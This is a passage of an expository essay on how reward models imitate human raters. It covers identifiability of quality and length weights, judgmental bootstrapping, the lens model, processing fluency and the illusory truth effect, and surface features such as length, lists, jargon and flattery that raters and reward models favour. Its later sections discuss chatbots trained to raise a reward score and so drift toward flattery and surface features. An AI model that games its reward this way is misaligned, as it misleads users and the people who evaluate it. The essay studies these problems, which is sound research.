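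| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, which may explain why models trained on them did less well on general requests. SHP did better despite its smaller margins. But four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly beat HH-RLHF even though its connectivity was much lower. The test's correct answers also came from another reward model, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model, not directly with people.

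### Quality or length?

Low connectivity causes a more serious problem when two features of an answer rise together. Suppose that a reward model looks only at quality, in points, and length, in hundreds of words:

score = a × quality + b × length

Suppose also that in every pair the judges see, one answer is one point better and 100 words longer than the other, and that this answer wins 88% of the time. The gap between the two scores is a + b, and a gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of winning, so a + b = 2. The data don't determine how to divide the 2 between quality and length.

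| What decides the score | Better and 100 words longer | Better, same length | Better but 100 words shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only quality (a = 2, b = 0) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Both equally (a = 1, b = 1) | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Only length (a = 0, b = 2) | 88% | 50% | 12% |

The percentages show how often each rule predicts that the better answer will win. All three rules have the same loss on the training data, and this would still be true after a billion more pairs of this kind. Yet they make very different predictions about a good short answer. In Pukdee and colleagues' terms, λ is zero, because the rules agree about every compared pair and disagree about other answers.

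Training still has to produce some values for a and b. Engineers often add a small penalty for large weights, and here that penalty would select a = 1 and b = 1. This choice would not be based on what the judges wanted.

To separate the two features, the judges need pairs in which quality and length don't rise together:

- **Different quality, same length.** The gap is a. If the better answer wins 82% of these comparisons, a is about 1.5, so b must be about 0.5.
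- **Same quality, different length.** The gap is b. If the longer answer wins half the time, length doesn't matter.
- **Better but shorter.** The gap is a − b. The better answer wins more than half the time only if a point of quality counts for more than 100 words.

Any one of these kinds of pair is enough, because it adds a second equation to a + b = 2, and there are only two unknowns. In real data, quality and length don't rise together in every pair, so a few pairs of these kinds usually turn up by chance. But if the differences in quality and length have a correlation of .95, it takes about ten times as many comparisons to estimate each weight with the same precision as when the differences are uncorrelated.

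The example also assumes that someone can measure quality, which nobody can do with a tacit standard. Pairs of equal length are therefore the most practical, because a computer can count the words and the judges only have to decide which answer is better. Neat formatting or a confident tone could still drive their choices in these pairs, even though length can't. Researchers need other pairs to separate each of these features from quality, and they can make such pairs only for features they have thought of.

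They could also edit an answer to change only one feature, as the exam researchers did with handwriting. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may fit badly when the winning answer is an edited version of the losing one, because the two are not independent. Edited pairs may therefore be safer for testing a reward model than for training one.

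## Can a model of the judge outperform the judge?

Someone with good judgment can still apply it inconsistently. An examiner may mark an essay more harshly when tired, and a strong application can make the next one look weak. Psychologists have tried to remove this inconsistency by fitting a formula to an expert's judgments and using it in the expert's place. Earlier studies had compared experts with formulas based on real outcomes, and the experts rarely did better.

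### Experts against formulas

Paul Meehl's 1954 review, which started Kahneman's tradition, compared two ways of combining facts about a person, an expert's judgment and a formula applied by a clerk. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) reports that, once one miscalculated result is corrected, the formula did at least as well as the expert in all of the roughly 20 comparisons available in 1954.

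Some of these formulas were very crude. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which of 3,000 Illinois prisoners would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than this count, but they were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

Grove and Meehl also summarize a much larger review, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. It covers 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. The eight studies in which the expert did better had nothing obvious in common.

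In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more, but they still seldom predicted better than the formula. There were many ties, so the review doesn't show that experts usually predict worse than formulas. Experience and professional training made little difference.

Clinicians raised many objections. Some said they used both methods. But if a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. Others said statistics about groups don't apply to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The odds matter even though the prisoner will play only once.

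People still had to decide what the formulas should count. One successful formula for predicting the results of electroshock therapy combined 30 ratings, some of which were psychiatrists' impressions of a patient's character. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that experts are good at noticing relevant facts and bad at combining them. He cites an experiment in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features predicted survival.

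### Fitting a formula to the judge

Building a formula this way requires a record of outcomes, which many experts don't have. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges how much danger each caller is in but only occasionally learns what happened to a caller.

Judgmental bootstrapping avoids this problem because it uses only the judge's own judgments. (It is unrelated to the statistical technique called bootstrapping, which resamples data.) The researcher first records each case as a set of numbers, such as a caller's age and number of past suicide attempts. The judge rates the cases, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

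predicted rating = b₁ × cue 1 + b₂ × cue 2 + b₃ × cue 3 + …

The researcher then applies these weights to new cases without the judge. Henry Wallace, later US Vice President, suggested in 1923 that such a formula could show what a corn judge was thinking. The formula doesn't have to reproduce the judge's reasoning, as long as it gives similar answers.

A regression fitted to a psychologist's ratings can be more accurate than the psychologist because it is perfectly consistent. If boredom makes the psychologist rate some callers too low, and the boredom is unrelated to the callers' ages or histories, the regression treats its effect as random error and leaves it out. But it also leaves out any insight that a weighted sum can't express.

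Goldberg tested which effect was larger with 29 clinical psychologists. They had used 11 scores from a personality test, the MMPI, to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Clinicians believed that they had to read these scores as a pattern, so a weighted sum of the scores should have been a poor substitute for their judgment. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's judgments, then compared the judgments and the weighted sum with the patients' actual diagnoses. The table shows the correlations.

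| | Judgments | Models of the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate psychologist or model | .39 | .43 |
| Average | .28 | .31 |
| Least accurate psychologist or model | .14 | .16 |
| All 29 psychologists' judgments averaged | .35 | .33 |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases when Goldberg fitted and tested the models on the same patients. Reusing the patients doesn't explain this result, because 72% of the models were still more accurate when he fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest.

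But the gain was small, and averaging all the psychologists' judgments of each patient worked better than modelling a single psychologist. Modelling that average brought no further gain, since averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A weighted sum fitted to the actual diagnoses reached .46, so a formula that copied the judges was much less accurate than the test scores allowed.

Robyn Dawes reported a similar result in 1971 for admissions to the University of Oregon's doctoral programme in psychology. The admissions committee's ratings of students correlated .19 with the ratings teachers later gave them. A model of the committee, based on test scores, college grades and the quality of the college, correlated .25 with those later ratings. But Dawes could find comparable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. With so few, the true correlation for the committee could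 plausibly be anywhere from about −.24 to .56. The comparison also left out everyone the committee had rejected, so it couldn't show how well the committee recognized unsuitable applicants.

### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. The judge can't see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues. The lens model uses two weighted sums of the same cues, one that best predicts the outcome and another that best predicts the judge's ratings. An equation from 1964 relates them to the judge's accuracy:

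r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- **r_a** is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- **R_e** is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
- **R_s** is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
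- **G** is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- **C** is unmodeled skill, the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and the judgments that the weighted sums don't explain. It is positive if the judge makes good use of combinations of cues, or of information that nobody recorded.

A model of the judge has perfect consistency and no unmodeled skill, so its validity is just G × R_e.

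Suppose predictability is .8, consistency .7, matching .9 and unmodeled skill .1. The first part of the equation is .9 × .8 × .7 = .504. The second is .1 × .6 × .714 = .043. The judge's validity is therefore about .55, while the model's is .9 × .8 = .72.

The judge would match the model only if the second part contributed the missing .216. That would require unmodeled skill of .216 ÷ (.6 × .714), or about .50, five times as high as in the example. If the judge's consistency were .9 instead of .7, unmodeled skill of about .28 would be enough.

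The word "consistency" is slightly misleading here. Someone who always applied the same complicated rule would rate the same case the same way every time, but R_s would still be below 1 because no weighted sum could reproduce those ratings. Replacing this person with a weighted sum would remove part of the rule along with any noise.

In practice, unmodeled skill is usually small. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, and the published version (2008) covers 249 tasks. In the 2007 version, the judges' validity averaged .55 and their models' validity averaged .64. Matching averaged .81, predictability .79 and consistency .80. With those values, judges would need unmodeled skill of about .35 to equal their models, but the average was .05.

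Goldberg's psychologists came closer to matching their models. Their unmodeled skill averaged .08, and about .13 would have been enough. The threshold was this low because the test scores predicted the diagnoses poorly, which left more for other kinds of insight to explain.

Judges' unmodeled skill also averaged .13 when they had to find the cues themselves, compared with .03 when researchers supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth think the judges were using information the researchers had missed. A person reading an essay also has to find the cues, so a model that uses a few measured features might miss more of that person's skill than the overall average suggests.

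Spotting Meehl's "broken-leg" cues is another unmodeled skill. A formula may accurately predict how often someone goes to the cinema, but anyone who hears that the person has just broken a leg can better predict whether they will go tonight. In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) accept that experts can spot such exceptions. But they argue that the exceptions are too rare to make up for experts' ordinary mistakes, and that experts tend to see exceptions where there are none.

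Camerer (1981) concluded in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He thought people could therefore use it "blindly" where outcomes are missing or vague. Armstrong (2001) later reported in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* on three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions. But models have a larger advantage when the outcome is objective than when it is somebody's opinion, which is a reason for caution in using them to judge quality.

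The result can also depend on how the researcher scales the cues. In a 1976 experiment by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, a rare case in which the judges did better. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and fitted the models again. This time, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they imitated.

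### Do the judge's weights matter?

In 1971, Dawes thought bootstrapping worked because an expert follows valid principles badly and the model extracts them. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he wrote, "I was wrong." He had had an assistant replace the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only their direction, so that higher grades, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. On average, the random weights did about as well as the judges' or better.

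The table shows correlations with the true outcomes. Each figure for random weights is an average over 10,000 sets, and the last column shows the highest correlation any weights could achieve on the same data.

| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
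| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Oregon teachers' ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

Equal weights beat the model of the judge in every task. They even worked for the ellipses, whose values came from multiplying pairs of features such as size and greyness, so the true rule wasn't a weighted sum of the features.

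Weights matter so little because different weighted sums usually rank cases in much the same way. Suppose one formula counts grades twice as much as test scores, and another does the reverse. If grades and test scores are uncorrelated, the two totals still correlate at .80. If grades and test scores correlate at .5, the totals correlate at .93.

Yu and Kuncel repeated the test with 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The researchers combined the seven ratings in several ways and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' work.

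| How the seven ratings were combined | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall judgment | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| One random set of weights for all candidates | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Simple sum | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

A single random set of weights beat the psychologists in 77% of simulations at Company A and in every simulation at Company B. At Company B, the psychologists did barely better than a procedure that changed its weights at random for every candidate. The simple sum used only the psychologists' own ratings, so the psychologists had noticed useful things about the candidates but combined them badly.

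This is good evidence that consistency helps, but poor evidence that bootstrapping captures an expert's sense of how much each cue matters. The experts contributed mainly by knowing which cues to consider and whether a higher or lower value of each was better. A supervisor's rating is also another person's judgment, so even here the researchers were partly predicting opinion.

When a standard is tacit, a large part of the problem is knowing which cues matter and whether each counts for or against quality. Higher grades are clearly better than lower ones, but a longer sentence or a more unusual word may improve one essay and spoil another. Weighting cues equally helps only after someone has found features that count the same way in nearly every case, and Sibley doubted that grace or delicacy had enough of them.

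### Is a reward model a model of the judge?

A reward model also imitates people's judgments. If it gave each answer a weighted sum of a few listed cues, it would be a bootstrapping model trained on comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(b₁ × difference in cue 1 + b₂ × difference in cue 2 + …)

Here σ is the function in the reward-model loss that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Instead of the weighted sum, a real reward model uses a neural network that takes the whole text as input.

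Reward models also benefit from averaging out inconsistency. Goldberg could average 29 judgments of every patient before fitting a model, but a reward model is often trained on only one verdict per pair, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs.

Errors that judges share also carry over to the model. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have the same misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will also weight it wrongly. In the lens model, removing noise raises consistency but doesn't improve matching. Suppose all the judges in the worked example like long answers too much, which lowers matching from .9 to .6. Even with unlimited judgments, the model's validity would then be .6 × .8 = .48, lower than the .55 of the original, inconsistent judge.

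The comparison is weaker for the choice of cues. Dawes's models used between three and eleven, all chosen by people who already knew which direction was good. A reward model learns its own cues, and nobody checks their directions beforehand. It could therefore learn some of what a weighted sum leaves out, such as a metaphor that works in one paragraph and not in another. But it can also learn errors that a cruder model can't. For example, a reward model can learn to favour flattery, because any flattery is part of its input. The model of the Oregon committee couldn't learn to favour applicants who flattered the committee, because it used only test scores, grades and the quality of the college.

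Many tasks for which engineers use reward models have no outcome to check against. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies with no measured outcome and studies that aimed to predict other people's judgments. Engineers can test whether a program works, so they can find out whether the reward model picks working code more often than the raters do. With poems, they can measure how well the model predicts raters' choices, but not predictability, matching or unmodeled skill, which require an outcome.

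Camerer's advice to use bootstrapping blindly is therefore risky here. It assumes that the model misses little of the judges' skill, and the evidence for that comes from tasks where researchers could measure outcomes. A model of a good reader judging poems might miss much more, and nobody has a way to check.

The largest difference is that once a reward model has been trained, a chatbot is trained to give answers that score higher on it, whereas Goldberg's patients didn't change their test answers to suit his formula. Validity is a correlation across a particular set of cases, so validity measured on ordinary answers may not hold for answers produced to score well.

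A college would face a milder version of this problem if it published an admissions formula that counted grades. Applicants could raise their scores by taking easier courses, and grades would then be less informative, even though the formula hadn't changed. Choosing the best of the existing applicants would be much safer, because they would still resemble the students the college had tested the formula on.

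Goldberg expected that an expert would be free to do other work once a model took over the judging. That makes sense if new cases resemble the old ones. But when a system keeps changing its output to raise its score, people have to judge the new output too, as they did in the backflip experiment.

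## Why does easily processed work seem better and truer?

A model trained on human judgments reproduces any error that the judges share. One likely source of shared error is processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to perceive or understand. Dark, sharp print, familiar phrases and sentences made of short words are all fluent. People tend to rate fluent things as truer, more beautiful or more competent, even when the ease has nothing to do with those qualities.

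### How ease could affect a judgment

The usual explanation has three steps. Something, such as having seen an item before, makes it easy to process. The person feels this ease, usually without noticing where it comes from. They then take the feeling as a sign of whatever they are judging, so the same feeling can make a statement seem true, a picture seem beautiful or an author seem clever.

According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people judge easily processed statements to be truer because experience has taught them that such statements usually are true. If so, they should be able to learn the opposite. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007), people were first trained on statements where the easy ones tended to be false, and afterwards they rated easy statements as less true. The habit also carried over to another kind of ease. People who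 learned it from statements whose print colour made them easy to read applied it to statements that were easy because they had seen them before.

The feeling itself is harder to observe. Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The face of illusory truth*, recorded 75 people's facial muscle activity while they judged new and repeated statements. Repeated statements produced small emotional reactions that predicted which statements people would call true. This fits the explanation, but the reactions may not have caused the judgments.

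### Repetition and belief

Repetition is the best-studied source of what makes a statement easier to process. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they judge the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones. They usually rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies of the illusory truth effect. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones on the same test, by 0.53 standard deviations. When the researchers compared people's first and second ratings of the same statements, the increase was 0.39 standard deviations. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) analyzed 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They estimated the effect at 0.37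 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time.

The correction was necessary because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant effect, which suggests that some failures never appeared in print. But the effect survived the correction, and it depended heavily on what happened when people first read the statement:

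| At first reading | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| People only read the statement | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| People judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| Something indicated that it was true | 0.70 |
| Something indicated that it was false | −0.18 |

These averages come from experiments that also differed in other ways, but judging a statement's truth straight away seems to remove most of the effect. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Someone rating AI answers may therefore gain little from being told to be careful, and more from having to judge each claim on first reading.

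The effect was also weaker for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary trivia (0.41). Henderson, Simons and Barr, in *The trajectory of truth*, found that the effect shrank over time but was still there after a month.

Fluency may not be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues describe another theory, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, making the statement seem to fit better with what the person already knows. The two theories are compatible, and both can explain why rewording a statement didn't weaken the effect.

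### Does knowledge protect people?

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a statement made people more likely to accept it, even when it contradicted what they knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition had this effect only on people who didn't know the answer. Fazio's team proposed two models of how the effect might arise, and Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, work out how the models' predictions differ.

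In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and go by ease only if they find nothing. In the ease-first model, a statement sometimes feels so easy that people say "true" without using their knowledge at all. Let K be the chance that people find the answer when they search for it, and F the chance that they go by ease when they reach that step. The models then make different predictions about accuracy, measured as the share of true statements that people accept minus the share of false ones:

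- knowledge first: accuracy = K
- ease first: accuracy = (1 − F) × K

Someone who knows half the answers and otherwise tosses a coin will accept 75% of true statements and 25% of false ones. If repetition raises F from 0 to .2, this person will accept 80% of true statements and 30% of false ones under the knowledge-first model, so the gap is still 50 points. Under the ease-first model, they will accept 80% and 40%, and the gap falls to 40 points. Repetition makes people more willing to say "true" in both models, but it makes them worse at telling true from false only in the ease-first model.

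Fazio's data favoured the ease-first model over the knowledge-first model. Schmidt and Heck tested both in three new experiments, varying how many of the statements were true. Their results also suggest that repetition lowers accuracy. But they couldn't reject the knowledge-first model when they allowed people's knowledge to differ between true and false statements. Such a difference is plausible because recognizing a fact may be easier than noticing that a statement conflicts with one.

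Whichever model is right, knowledge gives only partial protection against the effect of repetition. According to Ye and colleagues, repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer. But checking a statement on first reading protects only people who know enough to check it. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that such checking gave no protection against obscure falsehoods such as "The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield."

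### Print colour and beauty

If ease of processing makes statements seem truer, it should do so even without repetition. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in easy-to-read colours, blue or red, and others in harder ones such as yellow or light blue. Students called the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easy ones more often. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third the size of the repetition effect.

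*Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments in which colour contrast had no effect on truth judgments, even though people read the high-contrast statements faster. When the researchers combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. Repetition may work better than colour because it does more than make words easier to see.

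In similar experiments on beauty, Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998, *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments*) made pictures easier to process by first showing a matching image, increasing the contrast with the background, or showing the picture for longer. People found the easier pictures prettier or liked them more. Higher contrast also made pictures seem less ugly, so ease wasn't simply raising whatever rating people were asked to give.

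In 2004, the same three psychologists built a theory of beauty on such results. They proposed that the more fluently people can process an object, the more they enjoy it. This would explain why people like symmetry, clear outlines and typical examples of a category. It also implies that beauty depends partly on the person, since training can make a complicated piece of music easier to follow.

One objection to the theory is that a blank wall is very easy to process, yet people don't admire it. A defender can reply that ease pleases people only when it surprises them, as when a complicated pattern suddenly makes sense. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers measure ease separately, for instance by timing how long people take to process each item, they can explain any preference afterwards by saying that the favourite must have been surprisingly easy.

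### Long words and clever authors

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates in which 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more intelligent. Oppenheimer ran five experiments to test whether this works.

In the first experiment, he took excerpts from graduate school applications and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. Readers decided whether to admit the applicant and said how sure they were. Clumsy substitutions alone could have spoiled the essays, so he also used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and then a dissertation abstract that he simplified by replacing the long words with shorter ones. The last two experiments changed only how the page looked.

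| What differed | Readers | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original or thesaurus words (admission, −7 to 7) | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Translation, author named as Descartes | 39 in both rows | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Translation, author anonymous | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Simplified or original abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Normal or hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Normal print or a printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

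All the figures below the first row are ratings of the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. In the first four experiments, readers preferred the easier version. The toner experiment reversed the effect. Faint, streaky print is obviously the printer's fault, so readers seem to have overcorrected for the difficulty and given the author too much credit. In the font experiment, readers blamed the experimenter for the font because the instructions used it too, but they still rated the author lower. Knowing the source of the difficulty may therefore not stop readers from marking the author down unless that source is obvious at the time.

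The evidence is weaker than readers might expect from such a famous paper. By the usual two-sided test, the main comparison in each of the first four experiments narrowly misses statistical significance. All four results are in the same direction, which is some evidence of an effect, but the samples were small. The first experiment was the only one in which readers' ratings of the text's difficulty reliably accounted for the effect of long words. Oppenheimer also points out that his readers were Stanford students, and that experts might find their own field's jargon easy to read and be suspicious of writing that lacks it.

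### Hard-to-read fonts and careful thinking

If easy reading makes people too trusting, difficult reading might make them more careful. In 2007, Adam Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the one about the bat and the ball. Students who read the puzzles in a normal font solved 1.90 on average, while those given a faint, hard-to-read font solved 2.45. At least three bestselling books repeated the result.

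Later experiments did not reproduce the finding that a difficult font helps people solve math problems. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. The average scores were 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit.

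The original result depended entirely on a puzzle about machines making widgets, which 16 of the 20 students with the difficult font solved, compared with 4 of the 20 with the normal font. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the students with the normal font had apparently just done unusually badly.

Defenders suggested that hard-to-read fonts help only people who can solve the puzzles, but Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among Yale students or people who scored high on an intelligence test. The fonts did slow people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit for puzzles without numbers either. Hard-to-read fonts may still help people remember what they read, though the evidence is mixed.

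These failures don't refute the claim that ease affects how people rate a text, because thinking harder and giving a lower rating are different effects. But they are a good reason to be cautious about Oppenheimer's own font experiment, which had only 51 readers. They also count against making answers unpleasant to read as a remedy, since that probably won't make raters check them more carefully.

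### When ease is a good sign

Relying on ease is sometimes reasonable. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so if most people try to tell the truth, the true answer will come up more often than any particular false one, and repetition makes it easier to process. Clear writing can also be a sign of clear thought, because a writer who doesn't understand an argument will find it hard to explain. A reader with no time to check an answer may do better by trusting ease than by guessing.

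How well ease of reading predicts quality depends on how often bad work is also easy to read. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct answers are clear but only 40% of the wrong ones are. A clear answer then has a two-thirds chance of being correct, since .8 ÷ (.8 + .4) = .67. If a tool then makes 95% of both correct and wrong answers clear, a clear answer has only a 50% chance of being correct, but it feels just as convincing as before.

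Language models can write a wrong explanation as smoothly as a right one. A person who wanted to fake understanding used to need some skill as a writer. Advertisers and propagandists could already make a claim familiar by repeating it, but the repetition cost them money.

Ease of reading can mislead readers even without such tools. Oppenheimer cites research in which students who used more long words in their assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades. Readers who mark students down for long words may be penalizing the more able ones, although long words that fit are different from long words taken from a thesaurus.

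It is less certain how much ease of reading explains people's liking for machine-written text. The general readers who leaned towards AI passages in the experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues may have done so because those passages were easier to read, but the experiments didn't vary ease while keeping the content the same. Ease can't explain every preference, since raters often favour long answers, which take more effort to read.

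### Two answers side by side

Comparing two answers could make the effect of ease stronger. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people respond less to how easy something is than to whether it is easier than they expected or than what came just before. In one experiment they describe, people read out a list of words and non-words and said which they had seen earlier. They were more likely to wrongly recognize non-words like "phrawg", which looks difficult but sounds like "frog", than real words, even though they processed the real words faster.

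In a study by Dechêne and colleagues, repeated statements seemed truer only when people saw them mixed with new ones. Repetition's effect on how much people liked things also disappeared when every item was a repeat. A rater who sees a smooth answer next to a clumsy one is in a similar position to someone reading a mixed list, because the difference in ease is easy to notice.

Other evidence is less clear. Aktepe and Heck tested sudden changes in colour contrast, where this theory predicts an effect, and found none. Ye and colleagues found an average repetition effect of 0.38 when the same people judged both old and new statements, and 0.17 when separate groups judged them. The second figure comes from only five results, so the true difference between the two could easily be zero.

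Comparison could also weaken the effect. If two answers differ only in font, a rater can see this and ignore the font, as Oppenheimer's readers did with the faint print. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the rater has a reason to check. But when one answer is better written, the rater can't easily separate the pleasure of reading it from the quality of its reasoning.

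In most of these experiments, people judged one item at a time, so the results can't show which effect is stronger when two texts appear together. Researchers could test this directly with a clear and a clumsy version of the same answer. Some raters would choose between the two versions, while others would grade only one. Researchers could then compare how much the clearer wording gained under each method.

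## Do reward models learn the standard or its surface correlates?

If raters find smooth answers more convincing, a reward model trained on their choices will learn the same preference. A reward model can also learn to favour a feature its raters ignored, because answers with that feature happened to win more often. A slight bias in the score, whatever its source, can then grow into a strong habit in a chatbot trained to raise that score. More careful raters would correct only the biases that start with them, so it matters which of these processes caused the habit.

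### What raters favour

The longer answer won 56–63% of the comparisons in public datasets, according to a count cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Tom Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers that sounded assertive. The same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that people were more likely to choose an answer that agreed with the user's views.

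Later work has found more of these preferences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at 2,500 comparisons from a popular training dataset. An answer with a list beat one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without 54.4% of the time.

Even a single phrase can affect which answer people prefer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied "rather than", a phrase many readers now associate with AI writing. In two datasets labelled by people, containing the phrase multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.37 and 1.24, after adjusting for length. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with the phrase would win 58% and 55% of the time. In two datasets labelled by AI models, the odds were multiplied by only 0.99 and 1.09.

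Raters probably weren't looking for the phrase. Answers that contain it may also be more careful or specific, and counting wins doesn't show which of these features led raters to prefer them.

### Patterns that no rater intended

Suppose a rare phrase appears in just one answer in each of 20 pairs, and raters ignore it. The answers with the phrase will still win at least 14 of the 20 comparisons about 6% of the time by chance. Among 1,000 such phrases, nearly 60 would look like signs of quality, and a reward model could learn some of them. More comparisons would fix this, because the answers with each phrase would win closer to half the time.

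Other patterns don't go away with more data. Suppose a company collects comparisons between a strong chatbot that often writes lists and a weak one that seldom does. Answers with lists will win most of the time even if the raters ignore the lists, and another million comparisons from the same two chatbots won't change that. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Winning answers may have more of a surface feature on average, or the feature may rise and fall with real quality, so that the reward model gives it some of the weight that belongs to quality, as happened with length in the earlier two-feature example.

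A model may not use every pattern in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this in models that classify how two sentences are related. In the training data, for instance, the word "never" often went with contradictions. *UNMASK* edited cues like this out of the sentences while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the models' predictions changed. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the ten cues, while RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. To find out what a reward model has learned, researchers therefore have to change its input and measure how the score changes.

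### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to add more of the feature. Rewriting can change other things by accident, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version mentioned "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the flattering version began by telling the user they were right to ask.

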